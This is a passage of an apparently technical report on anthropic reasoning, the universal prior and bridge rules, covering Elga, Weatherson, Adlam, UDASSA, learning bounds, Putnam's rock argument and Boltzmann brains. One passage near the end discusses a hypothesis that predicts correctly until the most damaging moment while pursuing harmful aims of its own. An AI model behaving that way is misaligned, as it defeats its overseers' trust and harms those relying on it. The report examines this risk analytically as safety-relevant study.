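Premise 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Al was 10 per cent confident of heads the night before and, according to Elga, has no new evidence about the coin, so he should still be 10 per cent confident. He can't appeal to his memories of being Al, because he knew all along that someone would wake up with those memories.

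Elga isn't entirely happy with the consequences. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in his own mental state, each of which will be tortured if it *does* surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions.

Elga's principle would cover two identical robots with identical memories, but it doesn't cover a robot and a clump of dust. The robot and dust hypotheses describe the same world, which satisfies half of the definition of similarity, but the dust has no apparent memories and no experiences that could match the robot's. To include the dust, we would have to extend the principle to every position from which some decoder could extract the data so far. Before any data arrive, every position qualifies, so the learner would be back to odds of 10^39 to one.

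### Is there a right answer?

Not everyone accepts equal credence, even for genuine duplicates. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues that Elga confuses what economists call risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a case of uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks that being unsure which duplicate you are is also uncertainty.

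This gives Weatherson a reply to the coma case. Suppose Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, is one-sixth confident that the die landed on 2. Then she hears that Mack's horse has won. Now the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won the race, so her precise credence about the die becomes as vague as her opinion of the horse. Al is in the same position. On waking he learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al, and if he has no precise credence about who he is, he no longer has one about the coin. Having no reason to raise or lower his credence from 10 per cent doesn't give him a reason to keep it there.

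Weatherson would represent Al's opinion with a set of probability functions instead of just one. Al's credence that he is Al might be the interval from 40 to 60 per cent, and his credence that he is the duplicate might be the same interval. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a probability of exactly one half.

Once someone has fixed the programming language, a universal prior gives each hypothesis a single probability rather than a range, but different languages give different probabilities. If switching between reasonable languages can shift the gap between the robot rule and the dust rule by 50 bits in either direction, and we keep one prior for each language, the learner's credence that it is this robot and not that clump ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. That range seems to summarize the previous section's estimates more accurately than "equally likely".

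Weatherson also shows that equal credence gives strange results in infinite populations. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg. Each number must have probability zero, yet the probability that Morgan has some number is one. Dr. Evil also makes them all immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes so far on the right leg. Morgan then considers the probability that the left number is at least as large as the right. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers satisfy this and infinitely many don't, so the probability is zero. The same holds for any left number. But given any particular right number, the probability is one.

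The problem doesn't require an actual infinity of people. In another case, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he makes two duplicates and rolls again, torturing both on a six and making two duplicates of each on any other roll, and he continues this way until he rolls a six. The die gives Odysseus a one-in-six chance of being tortured. If he counts duplicates, his chance is over one half however long the process lasts, because the last batch is always larger than all the earlier ones combined. Weatherson doesn't regard these cases as a refutation, because a defender of indifference can give up the rule of probability theory that the cases violate, as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti did for other reasons. Weatherson just finds that rule more plausible than Elga's principle.

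*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) goes further and argues that no way of dividing credence between duplicates is rationally required. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In superficial self-location, different answers correspond to different possible worlds. For example, if you wake up without an alarm and don't know the time, you are really uncertain about how long a particular human being slept, which a biological process determined. In pure self-location, all the candidates belong to the same world and have identical experiences. You know everything about the world except which of them is you, and no process assigned you to one of them.

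Adlam tests whether bets can settle the matter with an example adapted from David Albert. Five copies of a sleeping woman receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and carers feed each copy in proportion to her number for a year. On waking, each copy has to bet on which number she has. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five have it. If they care about winnings in proportion to body mass, and mass ends up proportional to the numbers, they should all bet on 10, because that copy has 10/18 of the mass. Neither goal is irrational. Once the copies have chosen how much to care about each person's winnings, their credences follow from that choice, with nothing left to find out by experiment. Adlam concludes that in practice such credences only express what she calls a "caring measure".

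She also rejects the idea that equal credence is the neutral choice when we have no reason to favour anyone. The credences it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but we could also divide the outcomes into "1" and "not 1", and nobody thinks that those are equally likely. We can choose the right division for a die by looking at the physical process, but no process selects one of the duplicates as you, so we have nothing to check the division against. She makes the same point about the coma case. A coin toss determines who wakes up there, so the survivor is uncertain about which world he is in, and Adlam sees no reason why a credence of 10 per cent should carry over to a case where both people wake up.

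On Adlam's definition, most of the learner's uncertainty about robots and dust isn't pure. The two rules usually produce different streams, so the learner can use the data to tell them apart. The uncertainty comes close to being pure only when both rules produce all the data received so far. If they continue to agree forever, the ratio of their weights never affects a forecast. If they disagree on the next bit, the learner has to output some probability, even though no particular one is compulsory. Adlam would let it use the universal prior or almost any other consistent weighting.

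### Letting description length decide

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano developed UDASSA (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), the view mentioned earlier that uses the universal prior to work out which observer you should expect to be. It gives more weight to positions with shorter descriptions, even when the observers in them are duplicates who could not tell their positions apart from the inside.

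This can give very different results from counting. Imagine a row of 1,048,576 (2^20) identical rooms with identical people inside. The first room's door is green on the outside, and all the others are red. Suppose "the first room" takes 5 bits in the chosen language, and any other room takes 21 bits: one to indicate that a number follows, and 20 for the number. (This example ignores the short descriptions a real language would also have for the last room, the middle room and so on.) The first room has a weight of 1/32, and the other rooms have a total weight of about 1/2.

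Under Elga's rule, each person should put the chance of a green door at about one in a million, while description length puts it at one in 17. At odds of one in 17, £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £17 for a green door. If everyone bought one, they would together spend over a million pounds and get £17 back. In Adlam's terms, they would be acting as if the first person's winnings mattered 65,536 times as much as anyone else's.

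That looks like a serious objection, and it applies to dust as well. If the universe's coordinates start in deep space, the address of a dust clump at the origin takes almost no bits, while the address of a laptop on Earth still takes 346. The choice of origin alone would then make the clump far more probable than the laptop.

The view still works in the case that troubled Morgan. Suppose the serial number 0 gets a weight of 1/2, 1 gets 1/4, 2 gets 1/8 and so on, and the number of memory wipes independently gets the same weights. The weights add up to one, and the probability that the left number is at least as large as the right one is 2/3, whichever leg she starts from. Another language would spread the weight differently, but the total would never exceed one, so this view, unlike an equal division, avoids contradiction even with an infinite population.

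The disagreement is over whether one position in a world can be a simpler hypothesis than another. The philosopher David Builes, whose defence of indifference Adlam discusses, thinks it can't, and he takes this as a reason to treat all indistinguishable positions alike. A supporter of UDASSA thinks it obviously can, since "the first room" is a shorter description than "room 618,033". Builes seems right that nothing about the first room makes it a better explanation of what its occupant sees. But a learner with a universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs whether or not they explain anything, so it can't treat these positions alike.

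Hutter arrives at a similar weighting from an assumption that at first sounds more like Elga's. Under his universal self-sampling assumption, we live in a multiverse that contains every computable universe, and we are at a random location in a random one of them. "Random" here means that every program up to some maximum length is equally likely, which favours short programs for the same reason as in the 12-bit count at the start. Hutter contrasts this with the anthropic version that Nick Bostrom discusses, on which you are equally likely to be any human observer. Hutter's version doesn't need a definition of an observer because it samples any location, "living or dead". The sample therefore includes dust clumps from the start, and any grounds for excluding them must come from the data.

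It matters a lot how we choose a random location. If we draw a cubic centimetre and a second at random, every cell has the same chance, and the first room is no more likely than any other. If we instead draw the program *s* at random, easily described places get extra weight. Hutter assumes that the algorithms for both the universe and the observer are chosen at random, which suggests drawing programs. But his proof that simpler theories are more likely to predict correctly uses an observer who sees the entire universe, so *s* has nothing to select. The proof supports giving more weight to simple universes, but it doesn't show that a simple place within a universe deserves more weight than a complicated one.

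## How much data settles the question

Kosoy and Appel's argument ends with the claim that a learner needs a lot of data to find out how its observations connect to a world. How much it needs depends on which rival the correct robot hypothesis has to overtake. Dust-clump hypotheses are easy to overtake, but short programs with no dust in them last longer because they already predict well.

### Evidence in bits

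To compare two hypotheses, we multiply their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this form of Bayes' rule into addition:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + bits of evidence

Under the universal prior, the log₂ prior odds between two hypotheses are the difference in their lengths in bits. A hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival starts with log₂ odds of −20. It needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and 30 to reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor.

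The evidence that a bit of data supplies depends on the probabilities that the rival hypotheses assigned to it. If one hypothesis gave the bit a probability of 1 and its rival gave it one half, the bit supplies one bit of evidence for the first. Against the same rival, a hypothesis that gives 90 per cent to one value of the bit gains 0.85 bits when that value arrives and loses 2.32 when it doesn't. If that value arrives nine times in ten, the average gain is 0.53 bits per bit of data.

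### Every cubic centimetre of dust

This worked example is original to this report. It uses the idealised camera from the earlier estimates, which records 1,000 rows of 1,000 one-bit pixels thirty times a second. For now, it also assumes that the correct robot hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and that dust rules do no better than chance.

Against a single clump with a rule of the same length, *k* bits of data give the robot hypothesis odds of 2^*k* to one. (If the dust rule prints definite bits, the odds don't climb smoothly. The rule has a chance of 2^−*k* of surviving *k* bits, and its first wrong bit eliminates it.)

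The learner has more than one clump to consider, though. Suppose that each of the 3.6 × 10^86 cubic centimetres in the observable universe has a bridge rule of the same length, that all the rules start at the same moment, and that 10 billion of these cubic centimetres contain a working computer. (The earlier figure of 100 billion counted every computer that will ever exist.) The odds against being a computer are then 3.6 × 10^76 to one, so about 254 bits of evidence make them even. Any data that all computers would produce in the same form, such as a fixed header on an image file, can supply this evidence. The learner needs about 33 more bits to find out which of the 10 billion computers it is, and these have to come from data that differ between computers.

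The total is about 288 bits, less than a third of the top row of the first image. The camera delivers that much in about 10 microseconds. A thousand times as much dust would add only about 10 bits, so if the learner needs much more data than this, ordinary dust isn't the reason.

### The cost of describing a world at all

The length of the physics cancelled out in the example, but it counts in full when the robot hypothesis is compared with the 20-bit noise program. To overtake that program, the robot hypothesis has to make up for the combined length of its physics, pointer and decoder.

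The table shows how many bits of evidence this takes, again assuming perfect prediction. It uses the 346-bit pointer and both ends of Hutter's range for the length of physics.

| | Decoder of 1,000 bits | Decoder of 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of 16,000 bits | 17,326 | 116,326 |
| Physics of 160,000 bits | 161,326 | 260,326 |

One camera frame contains a million bits, so even the longest of these hypotheses overtakes the noise program about a quarter of the way through the first frame.

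Perfect prediction is a generous assumption, because the program would need a record of every chance event that affected the camera. Kosoy and Appel concede that specifying the state of the universe takes many more bits than the bridge rule does, though they see no special difficulty in learning the state once the learner has the laws and the bridge rule. A more realistic robot hypothesis would leave the chance events unspecified and assign probabilities to the data. If it gains only a tenth of a bit of evidence from each bit of data, the longest hypothesis in the table needs 2.6 million bits of data, which is still less than three frames, or under a tenth of a second.

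### Programs that describe only the picture

Overtaking the noise program is easy, and many other short programs can do it too. Suppose the camera stands still and one pixel in a hundred changes between frames. A program could give each pixel a 99 per cent chance of staying the same as in the last frame. Say this program is 300 bits long.

We can compare programs by giving each one a penalty for every bit that arrives, equal to −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. The difference between two programs' total penalties is the evidence, in bits, for the program with the lower total. The noise program's penalty is 1 per pixel. The copying program's penalty averages 0.08 per pixel, so every frame after the first adds about 920,000 bits of evidence for it over the noise program.

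The rival hypothesis has a penalty of about 81,000 bits per frame, so the robot hypothesis can gain at most that much per frame. If physics predicted every change in the picture, even the longest robot hypothesis would catch up within four frames. But some changes are random flickers in the sensor, which physics can't predict. If physics removes only 1 per cent of the penalty, the robot hypothesis gains about 808 bits per frame and needs 322 frames, or 11 seconds, to catch up.

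A better imitation could track the edges of moving objects and shift them by the same amount in the next frame, or it could simulate one room, with a lamp and a door, and leave out the rest of the universe. Each improvement makes the program longer but reduces the predictive advantage of simulating physics. The time the robot hypothesis needs to catch up is its extra length divided by the rate at which it gains evidence, and a good imitation can make that rate tiny. If the robot hypothesis gained one bit per hour on a 10,000-bit imitation, its longest version would take 29 years to catch up.

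A learner that relies on such an imitation predicts almost as well as one with the right physics, and it hasn't mistaken itself for dust. Its program describes a picture or a room but leaves out the rest of the universe.

### Why the mistakes run out

Kosoy and Appel anticipate a natural objection to their complaint about bridge rules, which is that a learner with the universal prior should learn such rules quickly. A bridge rule may be awkward, but its length in bits is limited, and the learner needs to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to predict as well as any thousand-bit program.

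The reply rests on a theorem whose simplest case has a short proof. In that case, some program of *n* bits prints the data exactly, all the learner's programs print definite bits, and their weights add up to at most one. At each step the learner predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it.

1. When the learner makes a mistake, the programs that predicted the wrong bit had at least half of the weight. The data eliminate them, so at most half of the weight survives.
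2. After *m* mistakes, the surviving weight is therefore at most 2^−*m*.
3. The correct program never fails, so the surviving weight is always at least 2^−*n*.
4. It follows that 2^−*n* is no greater than 2^−*m*, so *m* is no greater than *n*.

Each mistake uses up at least one bit, and the learner has only *n* bits to lose. With a thousand-bit program it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. (A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so the retort is more cautious than it needs to be.)

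Rathmanner and Hutter give a version for a learner that outputs probabilities. At each step, the probability the learner gave to the actual next bit falls short of 1 by some amount. Over an infinite future, these shortfalls add up to at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is the description length of the whole sequence and ln 2 is about 0.69. For a description length of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693, so the learner can give the actual bit a probability of 90 per cent or less at most 6,930 times.

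Solomonoff proved a stronger result in 1978, which also covers data that involve chance. Let *μ* be the true process, which gives each next bit a probability that a program can compute, and let *M* be the learner. At each step, take the difference between *M*'s probability and *μ*'s for a 0 and for a 1, square both differences and add them. The expected total over all steps is less than

*K*(*μ*) ln 2 + a constant,

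where *K*(*μ*) is the description length of the process. If we ignore the constant and take the longest robot hypothesis as the true process, the limit is about 180,000. An error of 0.1 in both probabilities adds 0.02 to the total, so the learner can be that far out on at most nine million bits. The camera records nine million bits in a third of a second.

Even this can greatly overstate how much there is to learn. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The total bound allows nearly a million errors. But after the learner has seen the image once, a short program can copy it, and a separate bound on future errors becomes small. That bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true process given the data so far. Similarly, a robot that has watched a room for a minute can predict it well without a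 full description of the room, let alone of the universe.

These theorems assume that some program describes the data, or at least the process behind them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts from a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption. A learner that mixes many predictors gives any data at least the probability that each predictor gives them, multiplied by that predictor's prior weight. The learner's total penalty therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/weight) bits, whatever the data. If the correct robot hypothesis is 260,346 bits long, the learner's total penalty is at most about 260,346 bits more than if it had known the hypothesis from the start.

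The same guarantee doesn't hold for a count of mistakes. Ebtekar and colleagues revisit Putnam's method of building a sequence on which a given predictor gets every bit wrong. One of two trivial programs, "always 0" and "always 1", gets at least half of those bits right. If the given predictor is the universal prior, no computable predictor could generate the sequence, so it doesn't undermine the proof above. They also doubt that a natural process would produce such a sequence.

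They also consider a learner that can look things up, so that its programs can be shorter by referring to stored information. If a robot's designers saved the technical specification of its camera, most of a 100,000-bit decoder might shrink to the address of a file. But storing old observations doesn't replace learning from them. After a long run of zeros, a learner that has been predicting all along gives almost no probability to a 1, while one that starts afresh with the zeros on file still gives it a substantial probability, because the programs it considers are tested only on the new data. A robot that lost its credences every time it restarted would repeat some of its mistakes.

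### Does the waiting time grow as the square?

Kosoy and Appel accept that the ideal learner makes few mistakes. One of their replies is that the amount of data a practical algorithm needs can grow faster than the length of the hypothesis. Their example comes from multi-armed bandits, problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's result. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action.

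The algorithm is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. At each step the learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy and Appel write that under the Russo–Van Roy regret bound, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows as the square of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the learner is at the start. If 2^*h* possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is *h* bits.

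The bound itself, which appears in Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, has a different form. It relies on a quantity called the information ratio, which is the square of the expected regret in one step divided by the information the step provides about which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the cost of each bit of that information. Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ. Then the regret in a step that provides *I* units of information is at most √(Γ*I*). The learner can't gain more information in total than it lacked at the start, which is the entropy *H*. The total regret over *T* steps is largest when the information arrives evenly, and this gives

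total regret ≤ √(Γ*HT*).

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) restates the bound in the same form.

Dividing the regret bound by *T* gives an average regret per step of at most √(Γ*H*/*T*), which falls to a chosen level ε once *T* reaches Γ*H*/ε². For a fixed information ratio Γ, this waiting time grows in proportion to the entropy *H*, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

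If Γ = 1/2 and the entropy is 1,000 bits (693 in the natural-log units the formula uses), about 34,700 steps are enough to bring the average regret down to a tenth of the range of rewards. Doubling the entropy doubles the number of steps to about 69,300. If the number of steps grew with the square of the entropy, it would rise to about 139,000.

The information ratio isn't always fixed, however, and Russo and Van Roy bound it separately for different kinds of problem.

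| Kind of problem | Limit on Γ | Steps that suffice | Effect of doubling the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result reveals what every other action would have earned | 1/2 | *H*/(2ε²) | Time doubles |
| Average reward is a weighted sum of an action's *d* features, with unknown weights | *d*/2 | *dH*/(2ε²) | Time doubles if *d* stays fixed, and quadruples if *d* doubles too |
| *N* unrelated actions, each equally likely to be best | *N*/2 | *NH*/(2ε²) | *N* is squared, so the time grows exponentially |

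A square can therefore appear when the number of features grows with the entropy. Kosoy and Appel may have had such a family in mind, although they refer only to multi-armed bandits. For unrelated actions, their statement understates the difficulty. Going from 10 bits of entropy to 20 raises the number of actions from about a thousand to about a million. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof that, for some priors, every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of actions.

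When predicting a camera image, the learner sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the task is most like the first row, where the time is proportional to the entropy. An upper bound on regret establishes only how much time is enough, and Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that takes the prior into account. So an upper bound that grows quickly doesn't by itself prove that learning is slow.

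This reply is about exploration in general. The entropy in the bound measures uncertainty about the best action, not about the correct hypothesis. A learner with two possible actions has at most one bit of it, whether its bridge rules take 1,000 bits or 100,000. (The comparison with a robot is loose, because the bound assumes that an action has no lasting effects. A robot has to choose among whole strategies, and there are far more of those.)

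Kosoy and Appel make the related point that longer hypotheses take more computing to find and test, which does apply to bridge rules. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible decoders, so an algorithm that tried every 1,000-bit decoder in turn would never finish. The learner lacks computing time here, but it may already have all the data it needs.

### The password game

Kosoy and Appel think the problem is worse when a learner has to act. In their example, an agent must enter an *n*-digit password. It gets a reward for the right password, and after a wrong one it gets nothing and can try again. With binary digits there are 2^*n* passwords, so the learning time grows in proportion to 2^*n*, while the description of the correct password grows by only one bit per digit.

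At one guess per second, finding a 20-digit password takes six days on average. A 40-digit password takes about 17,000 years.

This doesn't contradict the proof about mistakes. In the proof, a mistake eliminates at least half of the weight because the learner sees the correct bit. In the password game, a wrong first guess at 20 binary digits eliminates only one password in a million, which is about a millionth of a bit of evidence. An agent that predicts failure at every attempt makes only one wrong prediction, when it finally succeeds, but it earns nothing until then.

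The example is sound, but it has little to do with bridge rules, because an agent that knew exactly which computer it was would still have to guess the password. The outward half of a bridge rule could create a similar problem if a robot's motors ignored every command except one 40-bit code. But ordinary motors respond to most commands, and the camera shows what moved.

### Close rivals and rare mistakes

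A more relevant reply is that hypotheses that already predict well take a long time to separate. This is correct, and one example is the imitation that takes 29 years to rule out. How much of the wait comes from the bridge rule depends mostly on the size of the decoder. At one bit of evidence per hour, a pointer and a 100,000-bit decoder together add about 11 years. With a 1,000-bit decoder they add eight weeks, and nearly all the rest of the wait comes from physics.

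If data separates two hypotheses slowly, say by one bit of evidence per hour, they make almost the same predictions. Relying on the wrong one in the meantime is therefore usually harmless, but it causes trouble when the few predictions that differ are the important ones.

A robot's imitation program might extend any floor it sees in a straight line. The program would work in every room of the building and fail at the top of the first staircase. In the proof this failure counts as one mistake, the same as a wrong pixel in the corner of an image. The proof also doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so for the longest robot hypothesis it would allow one fall a day for 700 years.

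A long record of success does not remove all doubt. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a learner that has seen nothing but 1s. After *n* observations, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−*K*(*n*), where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest description of *n*. A program that prints exactly a million 1s and then switches to 0 is short, because a million has a short description. The learner therefore gives a 0 a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, although both probabilities are almost negligible. The data before the switch can't rule out this program, because up to that point its output is the same as that of a program that prints only 1s.

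Kosoy and Appel worry about a dangerous version of this, in which a simple program predicts the world well but carries out a computation with harmful aims of its own. If that program is 500 bits shorter than the correct hypothesis, it starts with 2^500 times the weight. The learner would overcome a 500-bit handicap against ordinary dust within half a row of pixels. But if the program predicts correctly until the moment when a mistake does the most damage, the learner gets no evidence against it before that moment.

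The learner can guard against this by declining to predict when its hypotheses disagree. This is the idea behind KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or report that it can't. But the learner has to decide which hypotheses to consider. If the correct one may be 500 bits behind the leader, the learner must consider every hypothesis with at least 2^−500 of the leader's weight. That includes a vast number of wrong hypotheses, so the learner will often decline to predict.

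Bridge rules matter here if the harmful program has a shorter one than the correct hypothesis does. Kosoy thinks this could happen if simulators wrote their output somewhere easy to find. If the two rules are equally long, they favor neither hypothesis, and any initial advantage has to come from the rest of the program. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help in either case, because both hypotheses have predicted all of it.

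## Dust clumps that fit the data

A typical dust hypothesis fails as soon as its clump produces a wrong bit. A clump that has reproduced every observation so far is harder to reject, because only the length of its bridge rule counts against it. With enough clumps, one will match the data by luck, and a complicated enough decoder can make any clump match.

### Matches by luck

If *N* clumps each produce a stream of fair coin tosses, each stream has a 2^−*n* chance of matching *n* bits of data, so we should expect about *N* × 2^−*n* matches.

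The 346-bit pointer from the earlier estimate chooses among about 1.6 × 10^104 combinations of a cubic centimetre and a starting second. Suppose that every one of them contains dust and that a single decoder reads them all. About 78 trillion would still match after 300 bits, and about one after 346. The chance of any match after 366 bits would be about one in a million, and the camera delivers that many bits before it finishes the top row of its first image. (Calculations in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.)

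A clump that has fit the data so far is no more reliable than the ones that failed. If a million people each guess twenty coin tosses, about one will get all twenty right, but that person's next guess still has only a 50 per cent chance of being right.

Each extra bit of decoder length doubles the number of decoders to try, which on average lets one more bit of the data match. Matching the whole first image therefore takes about a million bits of pointer and decoder together. The noise program loses weight at the same rate and starts at least 15,980 bits ahead, so dust clumps that match by chance never outweigh it.

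In an infinite universe with endless variety, one dust clump in 2^*n* matches *n* bits of data, so infinitely many clumps match however long the data is. But we would typically have to search about 2^*n* clumps to find one, and specifying which one it is takes *n* bits. For the first camera image, the search would cover a region more than 10^100,000 kilometres across, and the clump's address would be about a million bits long.

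Using an instruction such as "find the first clump that prints this image" as the pointer doesn't avoid this, because the instruction would have to include the image. If the image has a short description, the instruction can be short too, but then a program could print the image directly from that description, without a universe or a clump.

### A universe that contains every string

Hutter's string of counting numbers, which he calls an "All-a-Carte" model, is an infinite universe of this kind without the physics. Every string of *n* bits appears in it with a frequency of 2^−*n*, as in an endless series of fair coin tosses.

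In the sequence made by writing the binary numbers in order, the address of a string takes about as many bits as the string itself. For example, the numbers with fewer than 20 binary digits fill the first 9.4 million places, so the position of a 20-digit number takes 24 or 25 bits to state. Some strings also appear earlier, across the boundary between two numbers, but there are too few short addresses for most strings to have one.

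Someone who knew their location could make predictions. In Hutter's example, a person at the centre of the stretch 001011011 could predict seeing 0010 on the left and 1011 on the right. But a person who knows they are in this stretch already knows those digits.

Without an address, we know only that the data so far appear in infinitely many places. Since all strings of the same length are equally frequent, half of those places continue with a 0 and half with a 1. A learner that knows it is one of the lucky clumps, but not which one, is in the same position.

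### Decoders built to fit

The other way to get a match is to choose a clump and build a decoder around it. Hilary Putnam used this trick in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* to argue that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because it is always exchanging heat and other influences with its surroundings. If its states in four successive minutes are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", and the rock has then gone through A, B, A, B. The same method gives any object any sequence of states. Putnam used this argument against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the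 right functional organisation, which he took to mean running the right automaton. If every rock runs every automaton, functionalism gives no way to distinguish minds from rocks.

A dust decoder can copy the method by listing the clump's states in order and assigning each one the bit the learner observed at that moment.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He pointed out that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. A real implementation would also have followed the automaton's rule if it had started in a different state or received a different input. A pocket calculator that has added 2 and 3 would have shown 9 if someone had entered 4 and 5 instead, but nothing about the rock corresponds to the second sum.

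Chalmers conceded that this condition alone is too weak for automata without inputs, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would still implement every such automaton. He therefore put more weight on inputs and internal structure, and required each part of a complex automaton's state to correspond to a separate part of the object.

The universal prior doesn't include Chalmers's condition. A bridge rule only has to output the observations, so the prior allows a table made after the fact and penalises it only for its length. If the learner acts, its hypotheses must also specify what it would have seen after other actions, but no data will test the table's entries for those actions.

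We can calculate that penalty by counting short decoders. For a given clump, there are fewer than 2^(*n*−20) decoders shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each produces at most one string of *n* bits. Together they produce fewer than one in a million of the 2^*n* possible strings. So, for almost any data unrelated to the clump, a fitted decoder is about as long as the data.

Real data contain patterns, but a decoder can exploit them only by ignoring the dust. Suppose the data are 01010101 and the clump produces 01101001. The decoder could store the corrections 00111100, with a 1 wherever it has to flip the clump's bit. The data are simple ("01 four times"), but the corrections are as random as the clump, so a million bits of perfectly regular data would need a million bits of corrections. Once the corrections run out, the decoder outputs the clump's bits unchanged, and these predict the data no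 better than coin flips.

A much shorter decoder would ignore the clump and print 01 repeatedly. That hypothesis predicts correctly, but it is the alternating program plus an unused universe that adds at least 16,000 bits. It would be odd to say that a learner using this hypothesis believes it is dust.

### A universe that runs every program

A subtler way to fit the data is to choose a universe that runs every possible program and let the bridge rule select a convenient one. Hutter considers such a universe. A short program generates it, and it contains ours if ours is computable. But to select our universe, the bridge rule *s* has to include the program for our physics, which would otherwise be in *q*. The total length is therefore the same as for ordinary physics with an ordinary bridge rule, plus a constant.

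The trick would work if the prior didn't penalise long bridge rules. Kosoy has discussed a prior of roughly this kind. It favours physics with a short program and bridge rules that are easy to compute, even if those rules take many bits to describe. In one version, the bridge rule is a finite automaton whose states are connected at random. The worry is that a universe that runs every computation could then fit any data, because the bridge rule could select the right computation without any penalty.

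Kosoy answers that random connections rarely produce the right selector. Selecting a program of *n* bits takes about *n* states connected in a particular way. The chance that an automaton with *m* states contains this arrangement is roughly *m*^−*n*. With 1,000 states and a program of 100 bits, the chance is 10^−300, while the universal prior would give the same program a weight of about 10^−30. So moving everything into the bridge rule would make the hypothesis far less likely. The estimate is informal, but it suggests that a prior can allow long bridge rules without giving much weight to fitted ones.

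### Why counting suggests that we are Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists' version of the lucky clump is the Boltzmann brain, an observer that forms by a chance fluctuation, with false memories of an orderly past. McQueen and Müller (2026) explain in *Realism about the external world* that Boltzmann brains become a problem if the universe lasts forever, or for an extraordinarily long time, and keeps fluctuating at random, because they may then vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

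Matter left alone long enough settles into equilibrium, where entropy, a measure of disorder, is as high as it can be. Fluctuations occasionally lower it, but the probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the size of the drop. A lone brain needs a much smaller drop than a brain together with a planet and four billion years of evolution, so lone brains should be far more common.

Ludwig Boltzmann and his assistant Schuetz had already suggested in the nineteenth century that our whole region of the universe might be a fluctuation. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* quotes the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who concluded that, on this hypothesis, entropy is most probably at its minimum right now and the past described in our documents is "an illusion". The paper also notes that the hypothesis conflicts with observation. If our region were a fluctuation, astronomers looking further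 into space should find no more order than they already had reason to believe in, but they keep finding more.

We need the indifference principle to turn the number of brains into a credence. If a trillion Boltzmann brains and one ordinary observer share your exact state of mind, then by that principle you should be almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. But you believe in fluctuations because of physics you remember learning, and if you are a Boltzmann brain, those memories are false. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability, because the argument undermines its own premises.

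Some physicists respond by rejecting any model in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, uses this criterion to limit how long each cycle of an oscillating universe can last.

Physics alone doesn't supply the credence, though. Jones and Müller (2026), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, treat the Boltzmann brain problem as a case of what they call Restriction A, the claim that a physical theory can't always give joint probabilities for what all observers will see. They argue that the restriction already appears when someone makes non-quantum copies of a person. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, a theory can give the number of brains in each state without giving the probability of what you will see next.

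Description length gives a very different answer from counting. The weights of all the bridge rules whose output depends on a random fluctuation add up to at most one. If each rule has a chance of at most 2^−*n* of matching the learner's *n* bits of data, the expected total weight of the matching rules is also at most 2^−*n*. This bound holds for any number of brains, and it covers decoders with stored corrections as well as lucky matches.

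Compare an ordinary robot in the same universe. Its bridge rule took about 1,300 bits on the earlier estimate, so if it matches the data, it keeps a weight of 2^−1,300. After 1,300 bits of data, it has drawn level with all the matching fluctuations combined. After one camera image, it is ahead by about 998,700 bits. (This assumes that the physics program produces one definite history and that the robot's address is measured from the Big Bang, so a longer future doesn't lengthen it.)

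### Müller's answer

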